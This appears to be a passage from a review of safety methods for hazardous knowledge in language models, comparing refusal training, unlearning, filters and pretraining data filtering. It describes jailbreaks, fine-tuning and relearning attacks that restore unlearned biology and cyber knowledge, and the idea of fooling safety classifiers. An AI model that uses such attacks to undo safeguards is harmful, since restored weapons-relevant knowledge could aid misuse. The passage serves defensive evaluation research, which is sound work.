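Some developers care less about what a model knows than about whether it complies with harmful requests. Refusal fine-tuning targets compliance, and it did better than basic unlearning in *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained four small models on medical instructions and applied one safety method to each copy. Refusal fine-tuning with DPO and unlearning with gradient ascent both used 40,000 examples from the same family of safety data. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded when the researchers combined them with jailbreaks that none of the models had seen in training.

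| Model | Medical training only | DPO | Gradient ascent | Eraser | SKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.6% | 6.7% | 21.0% | 17.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.3% | 3.5% | 25.5% | 0.7% | 7.6% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 39.2% | 20.8% | 22.5% | 7.3% | 6.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.9% | 28.6% | 42.1% | 45.1% | 7.0% |

Gradient ascent eliminated compliance with the plain harmful requests, while models trained with DPO still complied with up to 2.8% of them. When the requests included a jailbreak, DPO did better on all four models, though only narrowly on the smaller OLMo. The unlearning was tied more to the wording of the examples than to the kind of request.

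Eraser and SKU are unlearning methods designed to correct this. Eraser adds random text around the harmful examples during training. SKU measures how the weights change when a model learns harmful behaviour, then subtracts that change. At least one of them beat DPO on three of the four models, so the comparison doesn't favour refusal fine-tuning in general. It does show that unlearning isn't automatically safer against jailbreaks.

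NPO did poorly in another test of this kind. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), a study of ways to make models ignore manipulative prompts, tried NPO as a baseline and dropped it because it still didn't work well after much tuning. The study used the version without harmless examples, which is the most likely to collapse, so the result is weak evidence about NPO with a retain term.

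### "I don't know" answers and filters

An unlearned model may also behave much like one that refuses. *Leak@k* (2025) added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option to the WMDP biology questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. The paper treats this as evidence that NPO removes the knowledge. A simpler explanation is that NPO lowers the probability of hazardous text. The test compares the probability the model assigns to each option's text, so the NPO model may choose the apology only because none of it comes from the forget set.

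In Dorna and colleagues' comparison on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, "I don't know" training produced a model far from the retrained one. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the objection that refusals reveal what was deleted. It adds the practical objection that somebody has to write the refusals, which is awkward when the task is to continue a piece of text and there is no question to decline. Neither objection matters much for weapons, where a developer doesn't need to hide that a subject is off limits.

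One advantage of DPO on TOFU is that the model still writes normally. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) used a jailbreak prompt to test models trained to forget a tenth of the benchmark's authors. The overlap between the model's replies and the forgotten answers was 0.30 after DPO and 0.12 after NPO, so the DPO model revealed more. But perplexity on the forget questions was about 15 after DPO and more than ten million after NPO. The models' written answers in Fan and colleagues' study showed the same trade-off on hazardous biology.

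A developer who controls access to the model can leave the weights alone and filter its inputs and outputs, which takes fewer resources than any of these methods. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2024 study of such guardrails by Thaker and colleagues. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* describes a filter that uses a small classifier to recognise prompts about the unwanted subject, then corrupts the numbers that represent those prompts before they reach the main model. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that it outperforms the other methods on WMDP, but they left it out of their experiment because the knowledge stays in the weights. They think it works no differently from a safety filter that returns a fixed refusal.

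They also argue that a filter doesn't remove the problem, because an attacker can try to fool the classifier instead. They suggest that this would be feasible but didn't test it. It is therefore unclear whether NPO or RMU would protect a closed model better than a good filter combined with refusal training. The filter also has the practical advantage of not changing how the model handles the prompts it lets through. A filter can't protect an open-weight model, because users can switch it off.

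## Relearning attacks and whether knowledge was removed

When Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on ten harmless biology examples, most of the hazardous knowledge came back. Experiments like this, called *relearning attacks*, fine-tune a protected model and measure how fast the lost knowledge returns. If it returns quickly, researchers usually conclude that unlearning suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it. That conclusion is justified only if the attack didn't teach the model the answers, and many relearning experiments can't rule out that it did.

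### Recovering old knowledge or teaching it again

Suppose an unlearned model scores 27% on virology questions. A researcher fine-tunes it on 500 virology papers, and it then scores 60%. The papers may have reactivated knowledge that was still in the weights, or the model may have learned virology from them. If a smaller attack also restores the score, the second explanation is less likely, but no agreed number of training steps separates the two. A reference model retrained without the virology data would provide a comparison, but almost nobody has one for hazardous knowledge.

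Training on unrelated text can't teach the model the test answers, but it may be too weak to restore suppressed knowledge, so a failed attack doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The ideal training text would be similar enough to the suppressed facts to restore them, but would contain none of the test answers.

### A test on facts left out of the attack

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an attack that comes close to this ideal. They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead, and that a developer trained the same model on text giving that year and then unlearned the fact. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the final weights give no clue as to which year was in the training text. With Y for the correct answer, θ for the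 trained weights and U for the unlearning process, the condition is

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge rules out a founding date in the Middle Ages, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 1948 and 1949.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

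1. Collect facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about one another.
2. Split them at random into two sets, T and V.
3. Unlearn all of them.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.

The facts in T don't help anyone guess the facts in V, so whatever the model recovers on V must come from its weights. The attack can work because the developer applied the same unlearning to both sets, and training that undoes the suppression of T may undo it for V as well. The result is a ratio:

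recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

The original model gets the same training, so practice with the question format doesn't distort the comparison. But the ratio doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores about 53%, and its margin over chance is about 80% of the original's. A model that guessed at random would still have a recovery rate of about 42%.

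Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining. The first paired twentieth-century events with their years. The second was a version of WMDP that left out questions drawing on the same information as others. The third grouped the MMLU subjects into ten categories with little in common and used four for T, one for V and five as the retain set. Each split had 157 questions, so the four splits in T had 628 in total. The researchers unlearned the facts as plain statements but attacked and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, because unlearning should remove a fact in every format.

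They compared gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts substantially, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After training on T, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets.

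Stronger unlearning didn't prevent relearning. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but training on T still recovered much of the forgotten information. The retain term therefore wasn't what kept the knowledge in the weights. Each accuracy has a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points, too small to change the conclusion.

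#### Facts added by fine-tuning

The results were very different for facts that the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented names and birth years, then unlearned them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. For comparison, a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V after training on T. If the original model knows nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is about what a model that never learned them would reach. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers had therefore apparently removed the fine-tuned facts, though both had failed on pretraining facts.

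TOFU and MUSE also test facts added by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it is. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. The birthdays might also have been easier to remove because they were random, although exact historical dates are nearly as isolated from one another, and relearning recovered those. The comparison uses only one invented dataset, so the size of the effect on other benchmarks is unknown.

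#### What the test can miss

A high recovery rate is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it was removed. Training on T might fail to recover other facts if the model suppressed each fact separately, because reversing one suppression would not affect the others. Deeb and Roger therefore tested the attack on a model that they knew still contained the unlearned facts. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, which pushed the model to suppress particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack raised it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect fairly selective suppression, though it might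 still fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

The test also requires independent facts, so it doesn't suit skills. Training a model on any set of programming exercises teaches it something about other exercises, so no split into T and V would make the two sets independent. The same may be true of the practical know-how involved in weapons work.

### Recovery from loosely related text

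A real attacker may have none of the unlearned facts to train on. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested what such an attacker could recover using public information. They unlearned WMDP's hazardous text from Zephyr-7B, chose 15 of the benchmark's questions and found public articles on the same subjects. They then had GPT write general background paragraphs from the articles, and made sure that none directly answered a test question. After fine-tuning on these paragraphs, the model answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the options, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

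The table gives the results for unlearning the text with LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices. The original model's grade was 5.92. With gradient ascent, the average grade fell to 1.27 after unlearning and rose to 6.2 after the attack.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

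These grades are for written answers, so the models had regained more than the ability to pick the right multiple-choice option. With RMU, however, Hu, Fu and colleagues easily restored multiple-choice performance but couldn't get the model to complete sentences on the forgotten subject. A paragraph that contains no direct answer can still help a model work one out, so this evidence is less conclusive than the T/V test's.

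Researchers disagree about how closely the training text must relate to the forgotten subject. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark from some of the same researchers, found that even barely relevant text recovered some knowledge and that more relevant text recovered more. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues attribute much of that difference to the relevant texts forming larger sets, so that one pass through them gave the attacker more training steps. When they gave every text the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage disappeared. When the forgotten subject was the Harry Potter books, meaningless filler text worked about as well as passages about the characters.

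A company that sells fine-tuning for a closed model therefore can't protect an unlearned model just by rejecting customers' data on the forbidden subject.

### Eleven attacks on eight methods

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then ran five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the activations or weights. The table shows each model's WMDP biology score before the attacks and after the most successful attack of each kind.

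| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
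| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 7.8 |

RepNoise trains the model to turn its internal representations of harmful text into noise, and PB&J projects activations. Circuit breaking had the best balance between forgetting and general ability. Prompt attacks raised its score by only two points, but tampering raised it by 40.

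The fine-tuning attacks each used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some of these attacks used biology papers from the forget set, so they could have taught the model some biology. But one small adjustment to the weights is very unlikely to teach a model a large part of a specialist field, so the fast recovery is good evidence that the knowledge was still there.

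Only TAR resisted the fine-tuning attacks well, with just one of nine adding more than 10 points. But it could barely hold a conversation, scoring 1.2 on MT-Bench, so its resistance is much less impressive. Among the models that still worked, RMU limited the attackers most, though Łucki and colleagues had found it the easiest of their three methods to reverse. The ranking can evidently change with the models and attacks used.

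These results are also useful to developers of closed models. Across 65 versions of the unlearned models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best prompt attack in 64 cases. In 60 cases, it matched or beat a separate prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute kept secret from the people building the defences. A short fine-tuning test can therefore give a developer a cautious estimate of what prompts might extract, including prompts not yet invented.

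### Why the knowledge comes back

One explanation is that most unlearning losses work token by token, making each word of a hazardous passage less probable but leaving the links between the words in place. To demonstrate this, Hu, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on lists of common first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then trained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". As "Anthony" became more probable again, so did "Mark". When the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, the model produced it in every test after 17 training steps. With three occurrences it did so in 23% of tests, and with one occurrence it never did. Strongly linked facts may therefore return together, which is a concern for subjects like biology, where many facts are connected.

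The form of the fine-tuning sentences also affects relearning. TOFU has many questions like "What is the full name of the author born in...?", with answers that all begin in much the same way. Yoon, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models either on other facts about the forgotten authors or on text asking for the full names of different authors. The text about different authors restored the forgotten names more effectively, although it never mentioned the forgotten authors.

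They argue that unlearning mostly lowered the probability of the standard opening and lowered the probability of the name at the end less. Fine-tuning on text with the same opening makes the opening likely again, and the name follows. When they reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer returned after enough unlearning, and the model kept more of its knowledge of other authors. Scientific papers vary much more in form than TOFU's questions, so standard phrasing probably explains less of the recovery on WMDP.

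#### Dominant and minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the cause in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a collection of vectors varies most. A few *dominant components* accounted for most of the variation, and many *minor components* accounted for the rest. The dominant components reflect what many texts have in common, while the minor ones carry more of what is specific to each text.

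For each direction k, they measured how much of the change made by unlearning the attack had reversed:

recovery ratio = (A_unlearned − A_attacked) ÷ (A_unlearned − A_original)

Here each A is the activation along direction k at that stage. A ratio of 1 means the attack completely reversed the change, and 0 means it reversed none of it. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and the attack often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components changed little, but those changes were harder to reverse.

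In a simplified mathematical model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive the approximation

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c · v · n)

where v is the variance along the direction, n is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. Take two directions, one with 100 times the variance of the other. By the time an attack has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. Ordinary unlearning therefore makes most of its changes where an attacker can undo them most cheaply. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear, so it explains the pattern better than it predicts how long a real attack would take.

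*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned models that appeared to have forgotten information with retrained models. Their internal representations differed from those of the retrained models by more than independently retrained models differ from one another. The unlearned models also recovered the information faster under attack than the retrained models did.

### Methods built to resist relearning

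Xiao and colleagues used their explanation to design Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which subtracts the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They combined it with the existing Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) technique, which removes dominant components from the gradient before each update. The base method in the table below, MLP Breaking, resembles circuit breaking and pushes the outputs of the model's MLP blocks towards right angles with the original outputs.

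Each cell shows accuracy on the forgotten facts before and after Deeb and Roger's attack, with four-fifths of the facts in T.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Historical dates | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 45.5–56.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% | 58.7–61.8% |
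| With MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% | 60.3–61.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% | 64.6–65.0% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% | 63.8–64.7% |

With the combination, the score after the attack was close to chance, and the MMLU score fell by at most 1.3 points. This is a large improvement on the methods that Deeb and Roger tested, and it applies to facts from pretraining, which are the hard case. Most of the gain came from CIR, since MCU alone did little. In cybersecurity, removing the dominant components on top of CIR lowered the score after the attack to 31.6%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 37.6%, which supports the explanation. In biology, the same comparison gave 26.4% and 29.7%, a difference that could easily be noise on a small test.

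The attack was also modest. T contains at most a few hundred short facts, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on a large collection of biology papers. Xiao and colleagues did not test the models against jailbreaks, and they warn against treating robust unlearning as a complete safety guarantee.

Earlier hardened methods did worse once researchers varied the attack. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise on a model supplied by RepNoise's developers. They recovered as much as they got by fine-tuning the original model, after searching a wider range of training settings than they had for other methods. They also note that TAR's developers had shown it to be vulnerable to fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. A defence trained against one kind of attack may give little protection against another, even one that takes less compute. Casper and colleagues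 reported in August 2026 that attackers had consistently undone leading unlearning methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and that nobody had thoroughly compared all the hardened approaches.

Less ambitious methods can still help in particular settings. Lu and colleagues found that a model unlearned with their method, DareU, relearned TOFU's fictional authors more slowly than one unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, though faster than a retrained model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents K-FADE, which doesn't resist full fine-tuning, but the developer can save the change it made to the weights and reapply it after a customer has fine-tuned the model. Reapplying the change lowered WMDP scores again, and worked much better with K-FADE than with the methods it was compared with. This helps a company that keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning, but it doesn't protect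 an open-weight model, because an attacker wouldn't reapply the change. *DETER* (2026) suppresses the subject during pretraining and reports more than twice RMU's resistance to fine-tuning on that subject.

### Slowing relearning without removing anything

Even if fast relearning suggests that knowledge survived, slow relearning does not prove that it is gone, because a method can make fine-tuning difficult and leave the knowledge in place. Some methods are designed to resist fine-tuning. For example, *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) presents a method intended to stop released weights from acquiring a capability in future.

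*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that how quickly a model relearns a task can be a poor measure of how much knowledge it kept. Two sets of weights can compute exactly the same outputs and still respond differently to training. The researchers made BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, unlearn a classification task, then measured how many training steps restored the ability.

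| Model | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| Never trained on the task | 75 on average |
| Unlearned | 252 on average |
| One of the unlearned models | 280 |
| The same model, rewritten in an equivalent form | 25 |

On average, the unlearned models needed more than three times as many steps to learn the task as models that had never learned it. Rewriting the weights of one unlearned model without changing its outputs cut its recovery time by more than 90%. The slowness came from how the weights were arranged, so relearning speed alone can misrepresent how much a model knows. The rewriting experiment used only one tiny model, but Rosati and colleagues obtained a similar effect on the filtered and unfiltered models of O'Brien and colleagues.

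They also prove that fast learning doesn't always mean that knowledge survived. In their example, a model has to output its input, which is either 1 or −1. It multiplies the input by a number a, which starts at zero, so its output initially reveals nothing about the answer. One training step on a single example sets a to 1, and the model is then always right. It learned an easy rule rather than recovering hidden knowledge. The T/V test excludes this case by design because it requires independent facts, and here one example reveals the answers to all the others.

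The T/V test can distinguish removal from slowing if the researcher also checks how well the model learned T. If the model learned T normally, a recovered score on V shows that the knowledge was still in the weights, while a score near chance makes removal the likelier explanation. If the model could hardly learn T, a low score on V is little evidence of removal. The researcher then has to try other training settings, and equivalent forms of the weights, until the model learns T.

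A retrained model provides another check where one exists. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses one to test unlearning in knowledge-graph embeddings, simple models that store facts as links between pairs of things. It gives the unlearned and retrained models the same further training, which includes none of the forgotten facts, and counts only recovery beyond the retrained model's against the unlearning method. It tries 48 versions of this training and judges each method by its worst result, so that a method can't score well merely by resisting one version.

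Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removal, since making the information very hard to reach could be enough. A method that only slows relearning could still be worth using in an open-weight model if relearning remains slow even after a determined search for faster attacks. The developer should then report how much computation the best known attack needs, and should not describe the knowledge as removed.

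## Building and checking a pretraining data filter

A good pretraining filter leaves much less for a relearning attack to recover, but building one takes several steps. The developer defines the subject to filter out, labels some examples, trains a classifier on them, decides how strict it should be, runs it over the data for every stage of training, and then trains the model. To measure the filter's effect, the developer also needs to train a second model in the same way on the unfiltered data.

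O'Brien and colleagues give the fullest public account of this work, for hazardous biology and models of 6.9 billion parameters.

### Deciding where the subject ends

O'Brien and colleagues aimed to remove whatever resembled WMDP's biology forget set, rather than define dangerous biology themselves. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and had to write their own definition of medicine. It includes physiology, virology and medical genetics but leaves out public health, psychiatry and pregnancy, though another team could reasonably have chosen differently.

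A filter's breadth can matter more for neighbouring subjects than for the target. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia with two filters. The narrow one removed articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled as biology, and the broad one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table gives the damage as a compute penalty, where 95% means an unfiltered model could do as well with 95% less training compute.

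| Test articles | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% |

The broad filter gained one point on biology but lost sixty on neighbouring subjects. The negative figures arise because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on filtered data used more of their steps on general subjects.

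### Labels, keywords and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues took their training examples from the papers in that forget set and from 66,360 papers on general biology. Nearly all of this is scientific prose, and a classifier trained only on it might miss the same facts in the news articles, exam questions and lecture transcripts found on the web. The researchers therefore had a small Llama model rewrite papers in these other forms, and a larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 web documents. They also added harmless texts from other fields, bringing the training set to 198,184 documents.

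Their pipeline has two stages because running even a small classifier over 410 million documents is wasteful when most have nothing to do with biology. The first stage uses a list of 6,178 keywords, which Llama 3.3 70B extracted from the hazardous papers and then checked for relevance. Some are highly specific, such as the names of virus families, but the list also includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". A document with fewer than two of these terms passes without further review. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents passed this way.

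The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned to classify text. It reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so they split longer documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above a threshold.

The most computationally demanding version of this pipeline, in which the classifier reviewed both stages of training data, added 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model. The paper's appendix shows that this figure covers the whole pipeline, although the main text attributes it to the classifier. Writing the synthetic examples accounted for about half of it, and running the classifier added only about 0.25%. These percentages count arithmetic operations, but filtering took a larger share of chip time. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is nearly a fifth of the roughly 15,600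 needed to train one model.

### Precision, recall and the threshold

*Recall* is the share of hazardous documents that a filter removes. *Precision* is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. On a test set of 30,330 documents, the keyword list alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, so 56 of every 100 documents it removed were harmless.

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10,809 hazardous documents | about 10,600 | about 200 |
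| 19,521 harmless documents | about 13,500 | about 6,000 |

Shilov and colleagues cite the two percentages as the performance of O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, but they describe the keyword list without it.

Neither percentage applies to the real training data. Precision depends on how common hazardous documents are, and they made up 36% of the test set. The 75,000 web documents give a better estimate of precision because the keyword list had flagged all of them. Llama labelled about 8,500 (11%) as hazardous. If its labels are right, about 89 of every 100 web documents that the list removes are harmless.

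The recall of 98% shows only that the list catches scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The only ordinary web documents in the test set were ones that the list had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. The test therefore doesn't show how many hazardous web pages use fewer than two of the keywords.

Lowering the classifier's threshold makes it miss fewer documents that should be removed but also remove more that should be kept. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much, so they set the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which removed about 5% of the documents in the second stage of training. At a threshold of 0.5, the same pipeline removed 2.0% of the documents in that stage and 0.94% of those in the first. The 0.94% fits the 11% estimate well, since 11% of the 8.4% that the keyword list flagged is 0.92%.

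In a summary of the project, O'Brien and colleagues write that they came to see removing too little as a more common concern than removing too much. They had expected losing nearly a tenth of the documents to do more damage than it did.

### Filtering every stage and training the twin

Their models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of more selective material, in a stage called *annealing*. Scientific papers made up 23% of the annealing data, so a developer who filtered only the web text would let in the richest source of biology during annealing. Filtering only the later data is no better. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training than when it began at the start.

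O'Brien and colleagues call their two main versions the strong and the weak filter. In both pretraining and annealing, the strong filter rejects every document with two or more keywords, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the annealing documents. The weak filter is just as strict in pretraining, but in annealing it keeps flagged documents that the classifier clears, so it removed only 5.0% there.

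All the models had the same design and settings and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering left less text, so the filtered models were trained on a little of it more than once to reach that total. In the weak filter's annealing data, the researchers also replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had approved, which kept the share of science about the same. Without these steps, a filtered model might do worse simply because it had trained for less time or on less science.

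The table shows the results before any attack. The two WMDP columns use versions of the biology test that have fewer shortcuts, where guessing scores 25%. The last column averages the scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP, 868 questions | WMDP, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
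| Keywords | Keywords (the strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier (the weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

The weak filter halved the model's margin over guessing on the 868 multiple-choice questions, from 18 points to 9. On the cloze questions, the margin fell from 11.3 points to 1.8. Clues in the answer options probably explain some of the 9 points that remained on the multiple-choice version. The model's MMLU score hardly changed.

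The comparison with the unfiltered model is convincing, but the ranking of the four filters is not. Their scores on the 868 questions are within three points of one another, and the paper elsewhere reports 34.7% for the strong filter instead of 35.4%. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the model trained with that filter scored seven points higher than the unfiltered model. Removing virology probably did not cause that gain, so differences of a few points between single training runs are weak evidence.

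The filter also had an advantage that a developer working on a real hazard would lack, because its keywords came from papers that include the ones specialists used to write the WMDP questions. A filter built from examples less closely related to the test might leave more of the tested knowledge in place.

### Anthropic's "33% relative" reduction

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at the AI company Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some with the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. They used its answers to WMDP questions as harmful examples and its answers to ordinary science questions as harmless ones.

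They tried six ways of detecting harmful text, ranging from matching a list of names to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules. To compare most of them they used the F1 score, which is high only if precision (P) and recall (R) both are:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The prompted Sonnet scored 0.96 and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list scored 0.61, but on a different, harder test. Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the researchers used the small model, alone or with a second method.

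Combining it with Sonnet in a two-step filter did not work, despite promising F1 scores. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they had used to compare the classifiers.

The small classifier alone worked best. At a threshold of 0.939, it reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% relative reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing:

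share kept = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 67%

The filtered model's margin over chance was a third smaller than its unfiltered twin's, a drop of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy. Each score has a stated error of 0.4 points, so the reduction in margin could be anywhere from 25% to 41% if the two errors ran in opposite directions.

Subtracting chance is reasonable and allows a comparison with the 6.9-billion-parameter models. On the full WMDP biology test, the weak filter lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 41.2%, a 42% reduction by the same formula, and the strong filter's reduction was 46%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so filtering could remove little measurable knowledge, and because Anthropic's test covered more than biology. Anthropic's filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, prose or code. Results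 in mathematics were noisier, better at some thresholds and worse at others.

Few published studies compare a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content but gave no precise details of what or how much they had removed, or how they had judged the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from a model's training text, but filters for individual harms were still to come.

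### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document can be mostly harmless and still contain a few sentences on the unwanted subject. In the educational web text that Rathi and Radford used, about 77% of documents had at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so removing the documents also discarded a lot of other text. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens instead.

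The difficulty is labelling them, since nobody has a large collection of text marked up word by word. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. The procedure was as follows:

1. Claude models described each feature of an existing autoencoder and picked out those concerned with medicine. About 600 remained after a quality check.
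2. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, at four standard deviations above the average.
3. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features at all, so that it covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

This was too slow for the full corpus, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a classifier on top of a 224-million-parameter model. That model reads in both directions because whether "virus" is a medical or a computer security term depends on the words before and after it. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web text, compared with 0.81 for one based on the larger ModernBERT.

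A labelled token can be filtered in two ways. With *loss masking*, the token stays in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict it. This keeps the sentence intact, though the model may still learn something from using the medical word as context. *Removal* masks the loss and also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never processes the word but has to learn from sentences with missing words.

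Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted medical text. They express the effect of a filter as a slowdown:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. An unfiltered model could therefore match the token-filtered model on medicine with less than 1/7,000 of the training compute. The token-filtered model would probably need its compute increased by an even larger factor to catch up, because its medical loss falls more slowly as compute grows.

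The exact figure for the 7,000-fold slowdown is uncertain because it appears to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the series. Compute for models trained this way grows with roughly the square of their size, so the smallest model in the series used about 1/900 as much as the largest.

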